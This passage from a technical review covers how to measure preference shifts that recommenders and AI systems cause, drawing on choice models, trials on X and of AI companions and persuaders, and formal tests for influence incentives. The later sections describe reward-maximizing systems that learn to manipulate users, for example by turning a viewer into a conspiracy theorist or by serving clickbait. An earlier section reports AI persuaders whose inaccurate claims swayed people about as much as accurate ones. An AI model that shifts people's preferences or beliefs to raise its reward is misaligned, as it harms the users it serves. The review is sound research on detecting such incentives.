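| Maya likes football more | 1 | 0.69 | 1 | 1.39 |
| Maya chooses less randomly | 1 | 0.69 | 2 | 0.69 |

The feed may have made Maya a keener fan, or she may have stopped lending her phone to her son, and these explanations have different implications for the company. Collecting more clicks on these clips does not help distinguish them, because both predict exactly 80% for June.

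A third type of clip would help a little, because a change in β multiplies every gap between Maya's likings by the same number. If football pulls ahead of cooking while cooking loses its lead over news, steadier choosing alone cannot explain the change. But even if every gap doubles, her tastes might have become twice as strong, so the records can never rule out a change in taste.

The problem is much worse without a choice model, because any series of click rates can be explained by a change in tastes alone or by a change in the way of choosing alone. For example, Maya might click football more and more to keep up with her colleagues, even though she prefers cooking throughout. Carroll and colleagues considered learning the choice model and the law of change together, using the Baum-Welch algorithm for models with hidden states. They argue that this would require linear dynamics and a hidden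 state of known size, and they don't expect either condition to hold for real people.

In their simulation, two conventions remove the ambiguity in Maya's case. Every preference vector has length 1, so tastes can change direction but never become stronger, and β is a known function of direction. If a user's clicks become steadier, the user's preferences must have moved to a part of the circle where users choose more steadily. This inference works because the researchers built the users that way, but someone applying it to real people could mistake the return of a borrowed phone for a change of taste.

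Even when the choice model is right, different beliefs about a person's preferences can predict the same clicks. Suppose the network assigns equal probability to Maya being a fan who clicks football 90% of the time and a cook who clicks it 10% of the time. It predicts a rate of 50%, as it would if it assigned all the probability to her being indifferent. Her later clicks could distinguish these cases if her preferences stayed the same, but the method is meant for preferences that may change. In Carroll and colleagues' experiments, requiring each belief to be a mixture of a few smooth peaks on the circle was enough to recover good estimates.

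### People who are still finding out what they like

A viewer might try comedies and westerns before discovering that she likes thrillers best, and her record could look just like that of a comedy fan whose tastes changed. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) model such a viewer in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. Her reward function is fixed, but she has to learn it by trying things, and an observer sees what she picks but not how much she enjoys it.

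The first assumption is only that the person is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that her average loss per choice, compared with always picking her best option, shrinks toward zero. The observer can then find her favourite by guessing the option she picked last. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the observer's total loss from acting on this guess exceeds her own by at most 1.

An observer cannot learn from a viewer's choices how much she likes the genres she never picks. Suppose she picks a thriller every time. She may like only thrillers, or she may like all genres equally and have no reason to switch. The two kinds of viewer leave the same record, however long the observer watches, so any estimation method will be wrong about at least one of them.

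The observer can learn more from a viewer whose mistakes follow a regular pattern. If she chooses according to a logit model and her estimates of her own rewards approach the truth, the observer can eventually infer how much she likes each option from her overall click rates. Suppose she picks thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and westerns 10%. With β = 1, she likes thrillers more than comedies by ln 2, or 0.69, and more than westerns by ln 6, or 1.79. With β = 2, both gaps would be half as large, so the observer needs to know β here too.

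This method averages over the viewer's whole history, which makes sense if her tastes are fixed. If she watched 100 comedies and then 100 thrillers because her tastes changed, the average would show her liking both equally, which may never have been true. Conversely, the 2022 network can infer a preference shift when a viewer has only discovered what she liked all along. Neither method tests whether the viewer's tastes are fixed or changing.

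An experimenter could test whether the viewer is learning by giving her good information early, such as a few well-chosen thrillers. If she is learning, she should move to thrillers faster, and her liking for genres she already knows well should not change. The result would be harder to interpret if the thrillers also changed her taste, so the test works best with brief, accurate information.

### People who answer differently

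Responses can also change because people express the same wants differently. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's comparisons of possible behaviours, and its algorithms assume a rule for how people make those comparisons. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) deliberately tried to change how people express their wants so that their answers would fit the assumed rule better.

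Participants learned a delivery game in which a vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short routes. One rule ranks routes by the points collected along the way, and another by how close the decisions are to the best possible ones. A route that picks up a coin while heading away from the destination can rank higher than another route under the points rule but lower under the decision rule. The researchers tried to move people toward each rule and compared their answers with those of a control group.

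| Intervention | People in each group | Shift toward the points rule | Shift toward the decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show each route's score under the rule | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach people the rule | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach the rule, then switch to a new game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Reword the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Slight, not significant |

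For the points rule, the researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" In a version of the game with random teleportation, they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to promote a third rule, based on expected future points. The shift toward that rule was not significant, but answers moved significantly toward the decision rule.

The significance tests compare individual answers, so they can overstate the evidence from nine or ten people. The small effect of rewording, in particular, needs a larger study. The "wants" were also points in a game the researchers had just explained. This makes it reasonable to treat them as fixed, but the results don't show how much wording matters when people judge things they care about in their own lives.

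If a video service relabels its "like" button "show me more of this", people might press it less often for a film they loved but don't want to see again. An estimator that uses one choice model for both labels would wrongly show a loss of interest. The service can test whether the new label caused the drop by randomly giving some users the old label and others the new one on the same day.

People may also change how they respond to recommendations so as to protect their preferences. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose so that the system changes their tastes less. An analyst who sees only falling clicks might conclude that these users have lost interest in things they still like.

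### Records from real services

The large-scale work most similar to the 2022 method comes from Netflix. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) fitted a choice model to the viewing of two million users in the United States, with about 7,000 titles. The model summarizes a person's viewing history as a current preference state and adds a bonus for each recommended title, to separate the effect of a recommendation from the person's own taste.

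An experiment tested the model by randomly making some categories more or less prominent and measuring which titles gained or lost viewers as a result. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with these measurements. This is good evidence that such a model can predict how people substitute one title for another on a real service.

Interaction records are weak evidence about preference shifts. Suppose someone watches a Korean drama in January and another in February. The January drama may have given them a taste for Korean dramas, or they may have had it for years. Economists have worked on separating these explanations since the 1980s, and Zielnicki and colleagues say that separating them was not their main interest. If their model simulated the same person without the January drama, it might predict less interest in February even if the drama had changed nothing.

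Many services also keep less complete records than the 2022 method needs. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compares the interests that users of a news app list in their profiles with the articles the app recommends and the ones they click. The recommendation logs cover only part of what users could have seen, and the app stores each user's current profile but not a full history of edits. Dated profiles would give designers a second measure of people's tastes to compare with estimates based on clicks.

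When the slates aren't recorded, it is easy to confuse a change in the user's preferences with a change in what the platform knows about them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment involving celebrity content, distinguishes what the platform has learned about a person from what the person likes. If the platform discovers that someone has always enjoyed celebrity news and starts to show more of it, their clicks on it will rise. An analyst with the slates can see that the platform changed what it offered, but to an analyst with only the clicks, the person's preferences would seem to have changed.

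### Language models as stand-ins for users

Researchers also use language models to simulate users. This seems to avoid the need for a law of preference change, since the language model can generate a person's likely reactions. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), each simulated user has a base profile drawn from a real person's history and a second profile that changes as new recommendations arrive.

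Such simulations can produce plausible preference shifts. *SimUSER* (2025) describes a test in which 50 simulated users saw only action and horror films, and rated 500 random films after 5, 20 and 50 pages of recommendations. They tended to rate action and horror films higher, especially after more than 20 pages. This matches the mere exposure effect, but descriptions of that effect presumably appear many times in language models' training data. The result doesn't show that real viewers would change by the same amount, or after the same number of pages, and the paper calls for validation on other data.

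Comparisons with real behaviour give reasons for caution about simulated users. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected three months of activity from 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou and tested how well language models could predict what each user would do next. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.5, scored only 44.55 overall. Newer models may do better, but the pattern of errors is more worrying. The simulated users were too active, too positive and too similar to each other, so a simulator like this could easily miss the people whom a feed annoys or drives away.

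Chen and colleagues also measured how much users' interests changed from one day to the next, on a scale from 0 (the same topics on both days) to 1 (no topics in common). The average was 0.63 for real users and 0.17 for users in a synthetic dataset. Scores can be high even when tastes stay the same, because people vary what they watch. Someone who likes sport, cooking and news, and watches sport and cooking on Monday and cooking and news on Tuesday, scores 0.67. The gap between the averages still suggests that the synthetic users were too regular, but it does not suggest that real users' preferences changed nearly four times as fast.

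Separate settings in a simulator can also interfere with each other. Designers often specify what a simulated user likes separately from how long the user tends to browse. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) finds that the browsing setting also affects the user's apparent preferences, and then distorts measures of satisfaction. To test for this, a designer can change only the browsing setting and check whether the user's choices between items change.

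*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) reports a similar test of a learned user model. The researchers changed past five-star ratings to one star in a category that people had loved, and the model's predictions of their reactions to a new item changed accordingly. This shows that the model uses a person's history, but only data from real people can show whether its predictions change by the right amount.

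### How estimates fail and how to find out

Poor predictions of unseen choices can show that the choice model is wrong. Other failures can go undetected even when those predictions are good, so they need separate checks.

Past recommenders may have been too similar. If all of them showed football to football fans, the records contain nothing about what a month of opera would do to a football fan, but the network will still produce a forecast. To test for this, a designer can train the network without any records from one past recommender, then have it predict the choices in those records. A large increase in error means the model depends on the recommenders it has seen. The designer should also check how often the new recommender's slates resemble anything in the data. Language-model simulators need a similar test, since *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) finds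 that their accuracy in travel-booking tasks depends on which assistant they interact with.

Long forecasts are risky because each simulated pick becomes part of the history used to simulate the next one. If each step has a 5% chance of sending the simulation seriously off course, about 40% of simulations will have gone off course after ten steps and 92% after fifty. The travel-booking study also found that simulators became less faithful as tasks grew longer. A designer can start forecasts at an early point in old records, simulate the recommender in use at the time, and compare the results with what people did one, five, ten and fifty steps later. The forecast is usable only up to the step where the error becomes too large. The 2022 test used ten-step records, which are far too short to support conclusions about years of use.

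Influences outside the records can make a recommender look responsible for changes it did not cause. During a World Cup, people watch more football and recommenders show more of it, whether or not the recommendations change anyone's taste. Chen and colleagues traced 180 purchases and similar decisions on Kuaishou back through users' histories. About 82% of the paths to these decisions ran through more than one part of the app, such as search, videos and live streams, and over 60% of the decisions relied on cues from more than three days earlier. An analyst who had only the video records could conclude that a video caused an interest that began with a search.

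Random variation in what people see can expose such hidden causes. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes that services record, with each item shown, another item the algorithm could have shown and the relative probability of each. Because chance decided between the two, the designer can compare their effects fairly even if unknown factors shaped both the user's tastes and the pair of items. If the ordinary estimate differs from this comparison, something outside the records is probably affecting that estimate. However, the comparison measures the effect of content as the current algorithm selects it, and a new algorithm might combine the same topics with a different tone or length. It also measures behavior, so the designer still needs a choice model to infer preferences.

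## Measuring preference shifts in experiments with people

A randomized trial assigns people by chance to either the system under study or something else, so the two groups are alike on average in age, taste, habits and anything nobody thought to record. An outside event such as a World Cup raises interest in football in both groups, so it can't explain a difference between them. The comparison group represents the baseline policy. Its preferences at the end are the best available guide to how the other group's would have evolved without the system, and the gap between the groups estimates the average induced shift.

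The average effect can be zero even when a system changes every user's preferences. For example, a feed might raise interest in football by 10 points for half its users and lower it by 10 points for the other half. A trial can't show how much the system changed a particular person, because nobody experiences both conditions. The result also depends on what the comparison group gets. Researchers have used baselines as different as a chronological feed and a chat about a neutral topic, and the measured shift may differ between them.

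### When a changed answer is a changed preference

Suppose listeners who get jazz-heavy playlists for a month rate jazz 6 points higher than a comparison group does. Researchers need to make several checks before calling this a preference shift.

Researchers should ask the same question more than once. Randomization makes the final comparison fair even without an earlier answer, but only repeated answers show whether the jazz group came to like jazz more or the comparison group came to like it less, and how quickly. However, asking can influence the answer. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often construct a preference when asked for it. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Asking both groups the same questions cancels this effect, unless the questions change how people respond to the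 system. A listener who has just rated jazz, for instance, may pay more attention to the next playlist.

The difference should also last after the exposure ends. A rating given while the last song is still playing may reflect a good mood. Carroll and colleagues include moods in the preference state, so a brief change is still a change in θ, but a modeler would represent it with θ quickly returning to its old value.

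Experiments need to measure beliefs separately from preferences, as in the case of Ruth and the fund. Listeners may only have learned that jazz includes the kind of dance music they always liked. Experiments also need to measure behavior separately, since people may play more jazz only because it is at the top of the screen.

### Changing the feed

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial on X, formerly Twitter, from the summer of 2023. The researchers randomly assigned active users in the United States to one of two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The chronological feed shows recent posts from accounts the user follows, while the algorithmic feed adds posts from other accounts and reorders everything. About a quarter of the 4,965 people in the main sample had been using the chronological feed beforehand,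 so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. That would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. About 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with about 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

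Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on these attitudes. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how much more warmly they felt toward their own side than the other. This agrees with an earlier study, described by Gauthier and colleagues, that replaced the algorithmic feed on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological one during the 2020 US election. The change altered the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but it had no detectable effect on political attitudes or polarization.

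The accounts people follow may explain why the two switches had different effects. People who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists. Their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off leaves those accounts in place, so people continue to see their posts. In a DR-MDP, the list of followed accounts is part of the world state s, and part of the algorithm's effect on θ passes through it. But the people in the two experiments had also chosen different feeds before the trial, and they may differ in ways the researchers could not measure.

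The results mix wants, beliefs and behavior. Following an account is behavior. Giving priority to immigration or crime is closer to a want, although someone could do so after coming to believe crime was rising. Opinions about the Trump investigations combine judgements of fact and value. The researchers asked about policy and current events only at the end of people's seven weeks on their assigned feed, so the result doesn't show how long the change would last after they left it.

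Earlier experiments had people deactivate Facebook entirely. Deactivating it in 2018, around the US midterm elections, reduced political polarization. Deactivating it during the 2020 election reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, but the effect missed the significance threshold that the researchers had set in advance. Deactivation cuts people off from the accounts they follow as well as from the ranking, which could explain why it had political effects when a chronological feed did not. It also removes everything else people do on Facebook, so these experiments measure the influence of the whole service and provide little evidence about the ranking policy.

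### Writing assistants and AI companions

A writing assistant that suggests the next few words can change what people say they think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 people wrote a short response about social media's effect on society. Some had an assistant that favoured one side, and a control group wrote unaided. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it, and significantly more likely to say they held the same opinion.

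The written paragraph is behavior, and the opinion is mostly a belief about what social media does. One writing task is also weak evidence of a lasting change, because people may answer in line with what they have just written. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which includes an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions, suggests that the assistant's views get into the text because writers stop searching their memories for ideas and start judging and elaborating on the ones the assistant offers. That can happen without any change in what the writers want.

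*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of AI companionship that comes closer to measuring what people want. The researchers altered a language model's internal activity to make it warmer and more personal or colder and more formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to different versions, and participants talked to their model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

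After the first conversation, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as ratings of warm models fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of cold ones rose by 0.19. Yet after the month, people with warm models scored 5.8 points higher than people with cold models on wanting future AI companionship, after adjusting for their answers at the start. Kirk and colleagues use terms from psychology for this pattern, in which "liking" fell while "wanting" grew.

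The researchers asked people about their desire for companionship before and after a month of use, so the study is good evidence that this desire changed during the month. People with warm models also became about 5 points more inclined to think that AI systems really are conscious, and some of the desire for companionship may rest on that belief. The researchers last measured the desire at the end of the month, so they don't know how long it lasted once the conversations stopped.

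In a separate trial with 1,506 people, one conversation with a warm model had no significant effect on the desire for AI companionship a month later. Giving the model access to a person's earlier chats did not make it more likeable or engaging. Four weeks with a warm model had no discernible effect on emotional or social health, and for emotional health the confidence interval reached only 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. Any average effect on emotional health in the general population over a month is therefore small, though some vulnerable users could still fare much worse.

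### Persuasion and donations

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages about it with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic. Elite competitive debaters, who could earn bonuses for persuading people, raised agreement by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

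In September 2026, the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among the conversations in this survey, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, so it deserves a little more caution than the main results.

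These attitude changes look mostly like changes in belief. The average number of factual claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive each kind of persuader was, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

In another of these experiments, 2,888 people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI system raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. The conversations changed how much people gave that day, but there is no sign that they made people want to donate more in the long term. Results might differ for larger or repeated gifts.

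Behavior can also change when attitudes barely move. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI systems ask people to sign real petitions. Across two experiments with a total of 14,779 UK adults, the conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one and 19.7 in the other. The kinds of conversation that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in one study and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the other.

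Eight strategies are too few to rule out a moderate link, especially since their effects on signing ranged only from 16.2 to 23.7 points. The separation is more convincing because the effects on attitudes were concentrated among people who had not supported the petition, while the effects on signing were concentrated among people who already supported it. The AI systems seem to have persuaded many supporters to act on a preference they already held.

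### From a trial's effect to a drift rate

Trials usually report a difference at the end, which must be converted to a rate per step for use in a model of preference change. The X trial is an example. Gauthier and colleagues don't report a rate per step, so the calculations here are this report's own, based on their figures.

Let one step be a day, so that the trial lasts 50 steps. Assume that the two groups started with the same average attitudes, that the index measures θ, and that everyone on the algorithmic feed drifts away from the baseline by the same amount each day. The drift is then

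0.124 / 50 ≈ 0.0025 standard deviations per day,

and the confidence interval gives a range from 0.0008 to 0.0042. About 15% of participants did not report keeping to their assigned feed most of the time, so the rate for people who really used it could be somewhat higher.

The assumption of a constant daily drift matters most. Perhaps the gap g between the groups instead approaches a limit M, with g′ = g + α(M − g). Different limits fit the same result:

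| Assumed course of the gap | Daily rate | Gap after 50 days | Gap after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant drift | 0.0025 SD | 0.12 SD | 0.91 SD |
| Approaches a limit of 1 SD | α = 0.0026 | 0.12 SD | 0.62 SD |
| Approaches a limit of 0.15 SD | α = 0.034 | 0.12 SD | 0.15 SD |

The forecasts for a year differ by a factor of six. An extra survey on day 25 would not have helped much, because the three versions predict gaps of about 0.06, 0.06 and 0.09 at that point, and the trial's margin of error at the end was more than 0.08. Choosing between the versions would take a longer trial or a far larger one.

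The assumption that everyone's preferences shift at the same rate is also doubtful. The shift on X seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved, but the sample was too small to test this reliably. Under biased assimilation, Democrats who disliked the conservative posts would have moved in the opposite direction.

Null results limit the drift parameter only over the period of the trial. For party identification and polarization on X, the reported estimate and p-value imply that an effect larger than about 0.04 standard deviations in either direction is unlikely. If drift is constant, that limits it to about 0.0008 standard deviations per day. A modeler should therefore give political identity a slower drift than opinions about current events, which fits Kanwal and Tran's layers. But a seven-week trial can't rule out a drift of 0.0008 per day, which would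 add up to about 0.29 standard deviations in a year.

If people moved toward whatever their current feed showed them, at the same speed in both directions, switching the algorithm off should have produced a shift of about −0.12. The estimated shift was 0.02, with a margin of error of about 0.04 implied by its p-value, so a reversal of that size is very unlikely. A model with only a feed setting and a drift rate can't explain this, but one that also includes the accounts people follow can, because the feed's content never fully changes back.

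For one-off persuasion, how fast the change fades matters as much as its initial size. If the AI systems' effect shrank by the same fraction every month, from 12.9 points to 1.9 over ten months, people kept about 83% of it each month. At that rate, if someone had a conversation like this every month and each one added another 12.9 points, the total shift would climb toward 74 points on a 100-point scale, which is hard to believe. Either later conversations must add less, or the effect must not fade at a constant rate, with most of the fading perhaps happening in the first few weeks.

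Hackenburg and colleagues leave the effect of repeated conversations to future work. The closest evidence comes from the month of daily sessions with AI companions. A single drift parameter would not fit those results, because people found the warm models less engaging with repetition but ended up wanting more AI companionship than people who used cold models did.

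## Testing whether a system is rewarded for shifting preferences

The trials of X's feed and of AI companions measured how much a system changed people, but they can't show whether the system's training rewarded it for causing the change. In the companion trial, the researchers set each model's warmth, so a training reward can't explain why the warm models increased people's desire for AI companionship. By contrast, training a recommender to collect clicks could reward it for shifting users' tastes, if users click more after the shift. In that case, better training could produce larger shifts.

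### Influence and the incentive to influence

Carroll and colleagues assume that the system always has the option of doing nothing, and they use the policy that always takes this option as the baseline for measuring influence. They write the person's successive preference states as

ξ^θ = (θ_0, θ_1, …, θ_{H−1}).

The natural evolution is the probability of each such sequence under the baseline policy, P(ξ^θ | π_noop). It consists of probabilities because chance events, such as making a new friend, also change what people want. A policy π influences the person's reward function if

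P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop).

An objective creates an influence incentive if this inequality holds for every optimal policy. In that case, no system can maximize the objective without changing how the person's preferences develop.

The definitions don't separate good changes from bad ones. A tutor that gets a student interested in algebra a month early influences her, and so does a system that stops her from losing interest. An influence incentive also requires that every optimal policy influence her. If even one leaves her preferences on their natural course, there is no incentive, although training might still produce a different optimal policy that influences her.

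As written, the sequence ends with the person's preferences just before the last action takes effect, so a system that acts only once could never influence anyone. The paper's examples of one-step influence make sense only if the sequence also includes θ_H, the person's preferences after the last action.

Bob's case illustrates the test under real-time reward, which scores each evening by the preferences Bob has that evening. Over two evenings, showing him conspiracy content both times earns −100 + 100 = 0, while doing nothing both times earns 10 + 10 = 20. Switching between the two earns −90 or −200, depending on the order. Doing nothing both times is the only optimal policy, so there is no influence incentive.

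Over three evenings, showing the content every evening earns 100 and inaction earns 30. The best mixed plan, which waits one evening and then shows the content twice, earns 10. At this and every longer horizon, the only optimal policy turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Two of the paper's appendix tables imply that influencing him becomes optimal at a shorter horizon, but the arithmetic and the main text both give three evenings.

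### A narrower test based on causal paths

Earlier researchers tested for incentives with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect a system's actions, the things they affect and the reward. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) restates the test, under which a diagram with one decision allows an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable X exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the action through X to the reward. For a person's preferences, θ, the chain is action → θ → reward.

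Such a chain shows only that the incentive is possible. In a particular case, the incentive exists if, for every optimal policy,

E[U_{X_a}] ≠ E[U],

given what the system observes when it acts. Here U is the total reward, and U_{X_a} is the total if the system acted as it does now but X took the value it would have had under some other action a. In other words, the system would earn a different total if it could set X independently of everything else its action does.

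A designer can't remove the causal chain from recommendations to preferences to reward by leaving preferences out of a recommender's data. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) show this with an example in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. Two students have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one because his friends are in the photos and the other because she likes politics. The recommender has identical records for both. If it shows them an article about national politics, the student who likes politics is more likely to click. Her interest affects the reward even though the recommender has no variable for it, and earlier recommendations may have affected that interest.

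The causal test and the influence-incentive test can disagree in either direction. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical objective that rewards a system only for making random choices. In Bob's case, the best policy would be to toss a coin every evening. That policy would change his preferences, so the objective creates an influence incentive, even though his preferences have no effect on the reward.

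The opposite happens in Bob's two-evening case, where inaction is optimal and doesn't change him. But if he became influenced without the system showing him content on the first evening, the system would earn 10 + 100 = 110 instead of 20. The causal test therefore detects an incentive to influence him, even though converting him would lose more reward on the first evening than it would gain on the second.

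| Objective in Bob's case | Influence incentive? | Control incentive over his preferences? |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices, three evenings | Yes | No |
| Real-time reward, two evenings | No | Yes |
| Real-time reward, three evenings | Yes | Yes |

Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition because accidental changes can also do harm. The causal test is more useful for predicting what might happen after an upgrade. A more persuasive system might give up less reward to convert Bob, and then two evenings would be enough.

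### What a longer horizon does

Theorem 1 in Carroll and colleagues' paper gives a condition under which a long enough horizon always creates an influence incentive under real-time reward. It covers finite, deterministic models in which the person has two possible preference states, the original θ_N and the influenced θ_I. A particular action moves the person from θ_N to θ_I, and nothing can move them back.

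The theorem compares average rewards per step over an endless future,

r̄(π, s, θ) = lim_{h→∞} U_RT(h) / h,

where U_RT(h) is the total real-time reward over h steps when the system follows π, starting from world state s and preferences θ. Let s_0 be the starting state and s′ the state just after the influencing action. If some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s′, θ_I) − max r̄(π_N, s_0, θ_N) > ε

for some positive ε, where the maximum covers all policies π_N that never influence the person, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon. Put simply, if the influenced person can supply more reward per step in the long run, it eventually pays to influence them.

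In the proof, reaching and taking the influencing action uses a fixed number of steps, so it can lose only a fixed amount of reward. After that, the influencing policy gains more than ε per step on average, so its total gain eventually exceeds that loss.

Bob's case as given does not meet the no-return condition, because he becomes natural again as soon as the system stops showing him the content. The incentive over three evenings was instead found by direct calculation. Suppose his conversion were permanent, and influenced Bob rated the content at only 11, just above the 10 that natural Bob gives to inaction. Over H evenings, converting him on the first evening would give a total of −100 + 11(H − 1), compared with 10H for inaction. The totals are equal at 111 evenings, so conversion would be optimal from 112 evenings, or just under four months.

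The theorem gives every future step full weight, whereas many reinforcement learning systems discount later rewards. If each evening counted 10% less than the one before, the extra point per evening would be worth at most 9 points in total, which would never make up for the 110 points lost on the first evening.

The horizon also determines which kinds of influence are possible. During training, a system that plans 5 steps ahead can't carry out a course of persuasion that takes 20. This is a good reason to prefer short horizons. Lengthening the horizon never removes a possibility, since a system can do in 20 steps anything it can do in 5.

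Even when a system can influence a person's preferences, doing so may not increase its total reward. Changing Bob's preferences takes one evening, but the system needs two more evenings to recover the reward it loses. A longer horizon can also reverse the result because it includes later losses.

All these effects appear in one of the paper's worked examples. Doing nothing earns 1 per step. A campaign of influence loses 10 in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero, and the system can't stop once it has started. The best choice depends on the horizon:

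| Horizon | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 step | The campaign has no time to change the person's preferences |
| 2 to 5 steps | Influence is possible, but doing nothing earns more |
| 6 to 15 steps | Influence earns more |
| 16 steps or more | Doing nothing earns more again |

A designer who checked horizons of 3 and 20 would find no influence incentive at either and might wrongly conclude that 10 was safe. Carroll and colleagues also construct a contrived case in which influence is optimal exactly when the horizon is odd.

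### Why a one-step horizon is no cure

A system that considers only the next click can still change someone, even though it can't plan to do so for later gain. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, misleading headlines get more engagement at first but leave readers disillusioned with the recommendations.

Suppose a trusting reader rates an ordinary news story at 2 and clickbait at 3. One piece of clickbait leaves him permanently disillusioned, after which he rates ordinary stories at 1 and clickbait at 0. A system that maximizes only the next rating shows him clickbait immediately, then ordinary stories, and earns 3 + 9 = 12 over ten stories. A system that plans for the next two stories, and replans before each one, never shows him clickbait and earns 20. A system that makes a single plan for all ten stories earns 21 by showing clickbait last, when there are no later ratings to lower.

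One-step clickbait creates an influence incentive, since the only optimal action changes the reader. It creates no control incentive over his preferences, because his disillusionment comes too late to affect the reward. These results depend on the baseline. A recommender has to show something, so the paper treats ordinary news as "doing nothing", a choice it describes as somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the baseline, switching to ordinary news would count as influencing the reader.

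A one-step horizon also fails to protect Bob if he already believes the conspiracy theories. The system receives a reward of 100 for showing him the content and −100 for doing nothing, so it keeps him influenced, even though doing nothing would have let him return to his natural state.

YouTube experimented with longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait. But a longer horizon could also reward a system for building addictive habits, which take time to form. A designer who changes the horizon to stop one kind of influence needs to check whether the new horizon rewards other kinds.

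### Short-sighted systems with long-term incentives

A system's effective horizon can also be longer than it seems. Suppose a recommender chooses whichever video it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, as YouTube's did in 2016. It makes one choice at a time, but the length of the session also depends on later recommendations and on how the viewer changes. Each time the company retrains the predictor on data from the latest version, the recommender gets closer to the best policy for the whole session. Carroll and colleagues argue that, with accurate enough predictions, it eventually reaches the policy that full reinforcement learning would find. Real predictions are noisy, and services also filter and reorder the results, so it is unclear how closely real recommenders approach that policy.

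Even a system that is rewarded only for immediate results can end up favouring long-term influence, depending on how its designers tune it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies this problem in terms of changes in an algorithm's input data that the algorithm itself causes. For example, a news recommender can make clicks easier to predict by driving some readers away or by changing the interests of those who stay. Such shifts can also be good, as when a collision warning prevents the crash it predicted.

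Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if a behaviour would improve performance, "revealed" if a learner with enough capacity and training would learn the behaviour more often than by chance, and "pursued" if the learner does it. In a one-step recommender, an incentive may be present but not revealed, because the recommender never observes the later effects of its choices.

One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move:

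| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current round's reward by half a point and raises the next round's by a full point. It resembles converting Bob because both give up immediate reward to improve later conditions. The researchers set the learners to optimize only the current round's reward, so they should defect.

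Ordinary learners almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The learners still counted only the current round, but they often learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Habitual cooperators score 0 per round and habitual defectors score −1/2, so the replacement step favours cooperators and reveals a long-term incentive even though the reward is unchanged.

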